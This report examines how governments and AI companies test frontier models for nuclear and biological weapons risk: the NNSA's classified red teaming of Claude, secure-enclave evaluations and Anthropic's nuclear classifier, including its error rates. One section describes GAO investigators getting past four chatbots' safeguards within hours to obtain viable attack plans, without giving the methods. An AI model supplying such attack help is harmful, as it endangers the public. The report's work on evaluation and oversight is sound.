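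The experiment also relied on cleared experts to judge the finished design. Nobody built the bomb, so the evidence that the design was credible is the judgment of people who knew how real ones worked. Without such people, a design team would have had to build and test a weapon to find out whether its design worked. A developer has the same problem when a model produces a design, so the experiment supports the government test even though it counts against the secrecy.

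Morland's case similarly supports the doubters. He was not a weapons scientist, but the government thought his article dangerous enough to sue over. The lawsuit also publicly confirmed that he was at least partly right, which is what the "no comment" policy exists to prevent.

Together, the two episodes change what a nuclear test should measure. If trained people can reach a credible design without secrets, the time and skill a model saves them matter more than whether it contains a secret. Three person-years is a rough baseline, although it comes from a single team in a different era.

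### Materials and training data

Many specialists in non-proliferation regard nuclear material as the main obstacle to a bomb and knowledge as a minor one. Spending on the Manhattan Project supports this view. More than 80 per cent of the money went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. Even with a perfect design from a chatbot, someone without nuclear material could not build a bomb.

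This is a good reason to worry less about nuclear help from chatbots than about biological help, since living agents can reproduce and the equipment for them is easier to find. But it has little bearing on who should do the testing. A model could also give advice on producing the material, which is one of the three subjects in the legal definition, so many of the correct answers are secret as well. The argument suggests that testers should spend less time on design and more on ways of obtaining the material.

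Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, raises a different objection. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies. When WIRED asked her in October 2025 about Anthropic's work with the NNSA, she called the promise that Claude would not help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier to stop Claude from revealing nuclear secrets serves no purpose if Claude never had access to them.

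Khlaaf's premise is probably right for the commercial versions of Claude. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, models in classified US settings have so far been able to read secret data but not to train on it. The Pentagon is discussing whether to let companies train military versions on such data, and her argument would not apply to those versions.

The conclusion assumes that a model cannot work out the secrets from open sources, but the physicists at Livermore did something close to that with a library. If the open literature is enough to produce a design, a capable model that has read it might produce one too. If it is not enough, the classified information includes something a designer needs, and an uncleared company cannot tell whether its model has worked it out.

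The remaining factual question is whether each model can reason as well as those physicists did. The garbled designs Wellerstein got from chatbots support Khlaaf's view of those models, but developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* justifies the work on the grounds that, as models become more capable, someone has to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. If Claude still cannot do so, Khlaaf is right about the danger, but it would take a test by cleared experts to prove it.

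### Expert checking without the developers' help

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get help with planning attacks. The tests involved conventional explosives and the power grid, so they provide no direct evidence about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But they show what government investigators can learn about a commercial model when they use experts and don't involve the developer.

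MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators chose four widely used platforms and randomly assigned two to each scenario. All four platforms resisted to some extent, such as by refusing requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards and had usable information from each within 12 hours. They then assembled plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience. The GAO published its report in November 2026 and withheld the prompts and the methods used to get past the safeguards.

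The investigators checked the chatbots' answers by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting specialists. In an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, a director at the GAO, said that a bomb squad commander had examined the material on explosives and confirmed that it would work. Walsh said the material contained no hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes make with confidence.

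The plans for the power grid had more faults. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls around the target. Walsh said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that experts still thought an attack on the grid would have had an effect. An ordinary reader would probably have found all four plans equally convincing. A visit was enough to catch the wrong roads, but judging the explosives took years of practice. Neither required nuclear secrets, and a company could have hired similar people.

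The GAO called the plans largely viable, but it did not measure uplift. Anthropic complained that the GAO had not compared the plans with what a person could find without a model. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered measuring the time saved to be outside its task. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. Both complaints seem fair, the second because a trained investigator may supply what a real attacker would lack.

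The evidence is thin in other ways. There were only four tests, and the investigators did not check every instruction and changed some of the checks for safety reasons. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the results applied only to a single point in time, lacked statistical significance and did not allow comparisons between platforms.

Because the GAO worked without the developers, the companies could not prepare, and the investigators used the same products, with the same safeguards, as a criminal would. That makes the tests good evidence that those safeguards could fail. But the GAO could not obtain a version with the safeguards removed, so it learned little about how much the models could help without them. Two platforms also deleted parts of the conversations afterwards, and the investigators could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error, which the developers could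 presumably have checked.

Secrecy about the method made it harder for the companies to respond. OpenAI reviewed the requests behind 325 of the responses and reran them on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified that result. Anthropic told the GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for any further detail the GAO could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards.

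## How a secret test of a commercial model is run

The GAO's investigators could work without the developers because they typed their questions into public chatbots. An NNSA tester whose question contains Restricted Data cannot do that, because the question would go to the company's servers, where people without a clearance might read it. The model's answer and the tester's verdict on it might also be Restricted Data. The government therefore has to run the model on a computer system approved for secret work.

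To run a model there, someone has to install its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers guard their weights closely because a thief could use them to run the model without paying and could strip out its safeguards. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with private data, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that usually either the developer has to hand over its model or the tester has to show the developer its questions.

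Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations, so it could not simply show the NNSA what people were asking Claude about nuclear weapons. When the two later worked on a safeguard together, Anthropic found the differences between a security agency and a private company harder to deal with than the technology.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

In its system cards, Anthropic refers to a formal partnership since February 2024, but its August 2025 account of the work gives April 2024 as the start. Axios also reported that the red teaming started in April. The two sides most likely made their agreement in February and began testing in April. That order fits the March release of Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model the NNSA tested.

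The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The NNSA probably used the data centres that AWS runs for top secret government work, which have no connection to the public internet.

With this arrangement, only people with security clearances can read the questions and answers, and Anthropic does not have to reveal any user's conversations. It does have to trust AWS and the government with a working copy of its model. The testers probably never handled the weights, since they only needed to type questions and read the replies.

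NNSA staff first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of three in its generation, and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. When Axios reported on the tests in November 2024, the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic and the NNSA have not said publicly how many people took part or what counted as a dangerous answer.

Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the NNSA was still evaluating its models after the pilot, and the company's system cards described the partnership as current as late as February 2026. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff could lawfully read, and the list became the basis for a nuclear classifier.

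Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose differently, as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The two purposes are compatible, because a company that gets its model into a secret cloud for testing has also overcome one of the obstacles to selling it to the agencies that work there.

### What Anthropic disclosed in its system cards

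Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) cover nuclear and radiological risks in almost the same words. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on these risks and did not publish the results from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gave the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". In the Opus 4.6 card, which has more than 200 pages, the passage is five sentences long, while the biological tests take up about a dozen pages.

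Anthropic has not explained what the metrics are. They could be the share of questions on which a model gave useful help, or a rating for each subject. Figures like these would let Anthropic compare one model with the next, but its engineers would not know which answers had worried the testers. The guidance might give them some idea, for example if the NNSA named a subject that needed stronger safeguards.

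Anthropic nevertheless had to make a formal decision that covered nuclear weapons, because the thresholds it used at the time applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas CB-1 and CB-2 cover only the first two. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The decision fell to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. They had detailed evidence on biology from Anthropic's own tests, but the only evidence Anthropic mentions on nuclear weapons is the NNSA's summary. Anthropic had good reason to rely on the NNSA, but it was poorly placed to question the agency's conclusions.

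Anthropic does not state in any of the three cards that the NNSA had tested the model the card describes, or that it had done so before release. It refers only to a partnership "to evaluate our AI models", so readers cannot tell whether the NNSA had examined Opus 4.6 by the time it went on sale, or only an earlier model.

Information seems to have flowed more freely from Anthropic to its partners. The company left some weapons-related thresholds and results out of the public system card for Opus 4, but it shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that red-teamed or evaluated the model before release.

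Secrecy also limited what Anthropic could conclude about biology. It had to judge whether Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic was less certain of the answer than it wanted to be, and said this was partly because "information access restrictions" limited its understanding of who might pose the threat and what capabilities they would need. A company can run trials with novices, but these provide little evidence about what a state programme lacks. Government knowledge may therefore matter more for assessing biological weapons risks from states than from amateurs.

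### The October 2024 memorandum

Six months after the red teaming began, President Biden made classified testing of AI models official policy. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on 24 October, called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios.

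Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* quotes the memorandum's instruction on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy had to test models' "capacity to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks" and evaluate their knowledge of the subject. It then had to report to the president and recommend any corrective action, particularly to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the department welcomed the memorandum as the first of its kind on AI.

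The duty to report the results to the president was potentially important. If a company ignored the NNSA's guidance, the president would have had a separate account of the danger and could have acted on it.

It is unclear whether the memorandum still has any effect. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which was a separate document. The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic survived the change of administration, at least until February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The tests began before the memorandum and continued under Trump even though he abandoned much of Biden's AI policy, so they seem to have depended mainly on the willingness of the agency and the company to continue.

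### Company staff with clearances

Anthropic's engineers do not see the NNSA testers' exchanges with Claude. The government could instead give security clearances to some of the company's staff.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories access to its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratories planned to use it for many kinds of research, including how to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review selected uses and advise on safety.

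This agreement was about using the models, and Engadget does not mention any tests of whether they would help someone build a weapon. But the same arrangement would help with such tests, because a cleared OpenAI researcher could read a secret question and the model's reply, and might be able to explain the reply from how the company had trained the model. A weapons specialist would probably miss the reason, because she does not know how the model works.

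A company researcher with a clearance could not share classified discussions with colleagues who lack one, so they would have to change the model on her recommendation without hearing the full reason. She would see only the secrets she needed to know, and the company could not quickly replace her if she left. She may also be inclined to play down the dangers of her company's model, and few people could check her judgement.

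### Secure enclaves

Engineers have also looked for a way to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that protects the data inside it even from the machine's owner. It can also prove cryptographically exactly which software it is running, a process called attestation.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this out with Anthropic and UK AISI, using an enclave on an NVIDIA chip in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

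1. Each organisation put its secret material on its own server, together with a fabricated imitation in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the imitations and set rules for how the program could use the real material and who would receive the results.
3. Both organisations reviewed and approved the program. They could also check the enclave's software through attestation services from NVIDIA and Microsoft.
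4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test and released the results only to the researcher.
5. The enclave shut down and erased whatever remained.

The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Agreeing on the test took far longer than transferring the material, running the test and returning the results, which together took 1 minute 11 seconds.

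The pilot put no real secrets at risk, because it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Claude and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's questions. It is therefore evidence that two organisations can agree on such a procedure, but not that either would trust it with something valuable. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that a larger system might leak information through the timing of messages between its chips.

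Google DeepMind (2026) has since used a model of its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which two outside evaluators tested in enclaves in Google's cloud. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies. They used unpublished questions, some from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI tests. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 pilot. But Flash-Lite was the lightest model in a family from 2025, so a leak would have harmed Google far less than a leak of an unreleased flagship.

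The US government's standards agency, NIST, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data. It plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

In principle, the NNSA could use an enclave to put classified questions to an unreleased model without showing them to the developer or taking possession of the model's weights. It would first have to be satisfied that the chip protected Restricted Data well enough, because a leaked weapons secret would do lasting damage. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that researchers found security flaws in earlier generations of the technology.

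Enclaves also suit fixed sets of questions better than red teaming. The 2024 procedure requires both sides to approve a program in advance, which works well when the questions are fixed and have an answer key. Red teamers adapt their questions to the model's answers, so they would need an enclave that allowed open-ended conversation. Someone with a clearance would still have to judge the answers.

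| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who reads the questions and answers | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | A top secret environment, prepared through AWS | Cleared government testers | High-level metrics and guidance |
| OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories | A supercomputer at Los Alamos | Laboratory scientists and, for selected uses, cleared OpenAI researchers | Whatever the cleared researchers may pass on |
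| Enclave tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Sealed-off computers in Google's cloud | The outside evaluators | Any results that the evaluators share |

### A cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it had set up a cloud for Restricted Data at the Secret level, in collaboration with AWS. *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026) describes it as the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data. It will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites across the country.

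Permission to handle top secret material does not automatically include permission to handle Restricted Data, which has its own rules. If no cloud had agency-wide approval for Restricted Data before 2026, the people who ran the earlier tests of Claude either worked under a narrower approval or had to keep Restricted Data out of their prompts. If they kept it out, they could still have used their classified knowledge to choose questions and judge answers, but they could not have asked about a real design problem in full detail. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has explained how they handled this.

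The NNSA plans to use the new cloud for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for its part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The agency has not said that it will test commercial models there. Amazon says it gives the national laboratories access to leading AI models, but does not say that these run in the secret cloud. FedScoop reported that AWS had also received $10 million for a pilot project, funded by the NNSA's weapons office, to try out AI in a classified cloud. The NNSA is therefore acquiring much of the equipment needed for regular classified tests, though for other reasons.

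If the government installed commercial models in the new cloud, its specialists could write questions containing real weapons data and store the answers legally. They could put the same questions to every new model and compare the results. Experts at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia could work on the same test from their own sites. Questions that required Top Secret data would still need a different system.

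The cloud might also make testing faster, because adding a new model to an approved cloud should take much less time than setting up a secure system for it. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said the agency could no longer spend five to seven years buying technology. He said the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computers for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does.

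### Where the tests can go wrong

The best-documented weakness is that the NNSA tested models that had already been released. It began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet a month after the public release. It was still testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet five months after its release and planned to continue for another three months. A worrying result would have come too late to stop either release, although Anthropic could still have strengthened the safeguards.

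The NNSA may have received later models earlier, but a developer may still be changing a model before its release. Anthropic's biological red teaming and uplift trials take so long that it ran them on earlier versions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The version used in a trial of Claude Sonnet 4 was probably less capable than the final one. For the two Opus models, Anthropic used automated biology tests to check that the early version was about as capable as the one it released. It had no nuclear tests for making the same comparison. The NNSA probably also had to choose between testing an early version and testing late, but this is an inference from Anthropic's statements about its own biological tests.

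Anthropic has also not said how it configured the models that the NNSA tested. In its own weapons-related tests, it often removed the safeguards and gave the model search tools. If the NNSA had only the public version, its testers may have learned more about how well the safeguards worked than about what information Claude could provide. Claude would also have been unable to search the web in a cloud without an internet connection. Later public versions can search it, so an ordinary user might have got better answers than a government tester. Both problems are inferred from how these systems usually work, and neither organisation has confirmed them.

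Some documentary evidence suggests that feedback is slow. Anthropic and the NNSA started developing safeguards together after a year of red teaming, during which Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. The NNSA may have passed on urgent warnings much sooner, so the year does not show how long a single result takes to reach the company. But a test that takes several months will often produce results about a model that the developer has already replaced.

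The shortage of cleared testers is entirely an inference, because the NNSA has not published any numbers. A tester needs a clearance, knowledge of weapons and some skill at questioning AI models, and most people with the clearance and the weapons knowledge already have demanding jobs. If a thorough test takes ten specialists two weeks, or 20 person-weeks, a company that released four major models a year would need 80 person-weeks, less than two people's full-time work. Six such companies would need 480 person-weeks, or about ten people working full-time for a year. The NNSA could probably test one developer's models with people borrowed from other work, but it would need a permanent team to test the whole industry's. Automated tests would reduce the workload, though cleared specialists would still have to write the questions and update them.

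## From secret findings to a filter a company can use

The NNSA gave Anthropic metrics and guidance on its models, but engineers cannot build much from metrics. On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a more practical result of the partnership, a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. The company had developed it with the NNSA and the national laboratories, and was already running it on some of users' conversations with Claude.

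### Building the classifier

The work started from the NNSA's list of warning signs, which Anthropic calls nuclear risk indicators. The agency wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully read it. The indicators are meant to separate conversations that may be about developing a weapon from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The announcement gives no examples, but a hypothetical one would be that a user who claims to be studying reactors keeps asking about things that reactors don't need.

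Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. They had to test it without classified examples or real users' conversations, so they and the NNSA used synthetic prompts, which are messages made up for the test. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* gives the number as more than 300.

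Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic revised its approach based on the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

### How the secrets stayed secret

At each stage the NNSA could give Anthropic a judgement without explaining it. If the agency marks a question as concerning, Anthropic learns that the question may matter to a weapon builder, but not what the right answer is. The classifier can work without the answer because it only has to recognise the request. The NNSA could therefore share some of what it knows about which steps matter without confirming any fact about weapons design.

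A detailed list of what worries weapons specialists is itself informative, so the NNSA presumably had to leave out or blur any indicator that would have revealed too much. Those indicators are likely to concern the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic cannot tell what is missing, and the test would not necessarily expose the gaps, because the agency's example prompts also had to be safe to share with Anthropic.

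The classifier also does not replace the red teaming, because it can flag someone who appears to want a weapon but cannot measure whether Claude's reply would have helped. It could still be useful even if Khlaaf is right that Claude has never learned any nuclear secrets, because a company may want to know who is asking for them.

### The test results

In preliminary testing on the synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning ones and did not label any benign ones as concerning. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic is the source for these figures and for everything below about the classifier's performance on real conversations. The NNSA checked labels during development, but that is not an independent test of the finished classifier.

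The figures are easy to misread. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations, but Axios first reported that it had instead mislabelled 5.2 per cent of benign ones as harmful, and had to correct its report.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages are enough to estimate the split. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole set and 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. The counts in the table are estimates calculated from these percentages, assuming a set of exactly 300 prompts.

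| Kind of prompt | Labelled concerning | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | about 208 | about 11 | about 219 |
| Benign | 0 | about 81 | about 81 |

The overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent is the least useful of the three figures, because it depends on the test set's mix of concerning and benign prompts. A program that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 per cent on the same set. If only one real conversation in 100,000 were concerning, a program that never flagged anything would be useless but still 99.999 per cent accurate. The rates for concerning and benign prompts therefore have to be looked at separately.

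The classifier probably catches most concerning prompts of the kind in the test, with a standard 95 per cent interval around the detection rate of about 91 to 97 per cent. It misses about one in 20, but someone trying to build a weapon is unlikely to stop after one conversation, so it would probably have more than one chance to catch them. Misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because a person whose way of asking escapes the classifier once may well escape it again. The chance of missing three concerning conversations in a row is therefore probably higher than the roughly 1 in 7,000 it would be if each miss were independent.

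The test produced no false positives among 81 benign prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of a few per cent. When an event has not happened in any trial, the statistical "rule of three" estimates the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, as three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7 per cent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign prompt in 27 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false positives in the test.

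Both calculations assume that the prompts were independent. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, so some may have been close variations on the same idea, and 300 of those provide less evidence than 300 unrelated prompts. Anthropic also revised the classifier after each round. If the final test reused prompts that had guided those revisions, the scores would overstate the classifier's accuracy on new prompts. Axios describes the synthetic prompts as material for both training and testing, while Anthropic mentions only testing in its own account.

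### False alarms among millions of conversations

Anthropic describes nuclear conversations on its systems as "rare but high-stakes". When a filter is meant to catch something rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are concerning. At the detection rate in the test, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 370,000 false alarms, or roughly 3,900 for every real case it caught. No team could read that many conversations carefully, and Anthropic's users would have reason to object if the company tried.

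The 370,000 is an upper bound, because the observed rate was zero and the true rate could be anywhere between zero and 3.7 per cent. The benign prompts also seem to have been about nuclear subjects, since the classifier's task was to tell harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Most people ask Claude about other things, and a request to tidy a spreadsheet is much less likely to set off the classifier than a question about reactor fuel.

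If one conversation in 1,000 touched on a nuclear subject, and the classifier never flagged the others, about 10,000 conversations could trigger a false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent would produce 370 false alarms, against 95 real cases. Four out of five flags would still be wrong, but a small team could deal with them.

A test with 81 benign prompts is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. False alarms would outnumber real cases unless the classifier wrongly flagged fewer than about one benign conversation in 100,000. To show this with the rule of three, Anthropic would need to test around 300,000 benign prompts with no errors, far more than the NNSA could check.

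False alarms are much easier to measure on real traffic. If the classifier flags 50 conversations in a million, at most 50 can be false alarms, whatever the users asked about. Anthropic must have such a count, and publishing it would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Anthropic announced that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no numbers.

### What happened on real traffic

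Anthropic added the classifier to its safeguards as an experiment and ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It found that real use was more complex and surprising than the synthetic prompts, which had been clear examples of harmful and harmless requests.

When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. A user who wants to understand a news story about a nuclear programme may use many of the same words as one who wants to copy the programme. The clean test result therefore did not carry over to real use, though Anthropic has not said how many conversations were affected.

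Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. This tool reviews several flagged conversations together, and with the extra context it correctly identified them as discussions of current events. It is acceptable for a first filter that takes little compute to flag too many conversations if a more careful tool then reviews them.

The second step can also make mistakes, and Anthropic gives no error rate for it. If it wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the real cases, the two steps together would catch about 90 per cent instead of 95. According to the announcement, the NNSA contributed the indicators and the checks on synthetic prompts, but Anthropic decided that the flagged conversations were harmless. It needed no clearance to recognise a chat about the news, but a technical conversation could be much harder to judge without one.

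The classifier also caught some prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude in the usual way and did not know the classifier was running. That makes this better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect. But the prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic does not say how many the classifier missed. This is also the only example the company gives of the classifier catching something harmful in use. Anthropic mentions no case of a real user seeking help with a nuclear weapon. There may have been none, or it may have preferred not to discuss them.

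Nobody can directly count the concerning conversations that the classifier misses among real users, because it gives them the same benign label as harmless ones. Anthropic could estimate their number by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations about nuclear subjects, but some of those readers would need the NNSA's knowledge to recognise a subtle case.

It is not entirely clear what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool to flag potential nuclear*, a report for the trade publication Exchange Monitor, wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Anthropic's announcement instead describes monitoring, in which the classifier flags a conversation for review and the user may notice nothing. Salem also mentioned radiological "dirty bombs", whereas the announcement refers to nuclear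 weapons.

A wrong block denies a student an answer, as with the biology filters on Claude Fable 5.2, while a wrong flag takes up staff time and reduces the user's privacy. Outsiders can count refusals, as the GAO's investigators could when they tested four chatbots, but they cannot see silent flags. If the classifier only monitors, independent researchers need Anthropic's help to measure its performance.

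### Whether other developers have adopted it

Anthropic wanted the project to be a blueprint for other developers. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

That may be true of the software, but Anthropic planned for other developers to build their safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". Each company would need NNSA's agreement to use the indicators and time from NNSA specialists to check the labels. The method also works only if the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the classifier.

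Five months after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security listed keyword-flagging classifiers as one safeguard developers could apply, and linked to Anthropic's work. It did not report that any other member had adopted the method. The same passage noted "substantial uncertainty" about what further measures the field needs and which industry should implement them.

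The update is mostly about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. In 2025 the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, where experts on AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might help people misuse civilian nuclear technology. They found it hard to make progress on weapons without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information, so the Forum concentrated on theft and sabotage, which it could study more openly. This supports Anthropic's claim that a private company cannot assess the weapons risk alone, since a group of the largest AI companies, with help from outside experts, chose to work on other risks.

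The Forum's findings also suggest that Anthropic's classifier is likely to miss some requests for help with theft or sabotage. An AI model might help a thief or saboteur by combining public information about a facility's layout and suppliers, planning an attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive staff. Hardly any of this is specific to nuclear technology, and the experts found it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that was dangerous by itself. A classifier that looks for signs of weapons development could easily miss a request for help with a deceptive email to a power station. Developers would need other safeguards against theft and sabotage, probably the same ones that protect power grids and other infrastructure.

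The lack of reported adoption is weak evidence that nobody has adopted the classifier. According to its page *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Frontier Model Forum releases material on these risks only after domain experts have reviewed it, because publishing it could be hazardous. A member might therefore be using the method without saying so, and outsiders cannot tell how many companies, if any, have adopted it.

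### Whether Anthropic still uses it

The classifier's status after 2025 is also uncertain. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework to comply with California's AI safety law, and it covers nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical and biological ones. But the summary of Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists evaluations for chemical and biological weapons and none for nuclear ones. Neither document settles whether Anthropic still uses the classifier, since a company can run a classifier on its traffic without testing each new model for nuclear risks, or test the models without running a classifier.

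The government's side of the partnership came into doubt in early 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. The statement does not mention the classifier.

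Trump's order concerned the government's use of Claude, while the classifier runs on Anthropic's own traffic, so the company could in principle have kept running it. Keeping it up to date would be harder, because the NNSA based its indicators on red teaming that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and later models may be able to help with steps that earlier ones got wrong. Without the agency, Anthropic could write new synthetic prompts and retrain the classifier, but it would have no one with access to the classified record to check the labels.

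## Chemical and biological testing by national laboratories and government institutes

Governments do a lot of chemical and biological testing of AI models, and can draw on their own laboratories, permits and knowledge of likely attackers. But a company could also check a biology filter without government help by hiring virologists, who could look up most of the answers.

### Laboratories, licences and threat assessments

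The surest way to check a model's advice on a dangerous pathogen is to test it in a laboratory, but few laboratories are allowed to. Work with the deadliest viruses requires a laboratory at the highest level of containment. Governments run or fund many of these, though some US universities have one. In the United States, anyone who wants to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. British law requires anyone holding agents on a similar list to notify the Home Office, and it lets the police inspect their security.

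The rules on chemical weapons are tighter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows countries to make only small amounts of the most dangerous agents, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. In Britain, making or possessing them without a licence is a crime. Much of the lawful work takes place at defence sites, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) at Porton Down in England and the US Army's chemical and biological centre in Maryland. Scientists there have handled agents that university chemists have only read about.

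Governments also assess which agents a terrorist group could plausibly obtain and use, and they classify much of that work. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security does a large share of these assessments. A tester who had read one could choose a test that imitates the step where real groups tend to fail.

Permits to handle dangerous materials give a government laboratory a real advantage only when trained staff test a model's advice themselves. Trials of whether a chatbot helps novices use harmless tasks, which need no special permit, whoever runs them, because no responsible laboratory would give a novice a dangerous virus.

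### OpenAI's study with Los Alamos

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how AI models help people at the laboratory bench. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on written tasks related to biological threats and found a "mild uplift", according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). But someone who can describe a procedure correctly may still be unable to carry it out.

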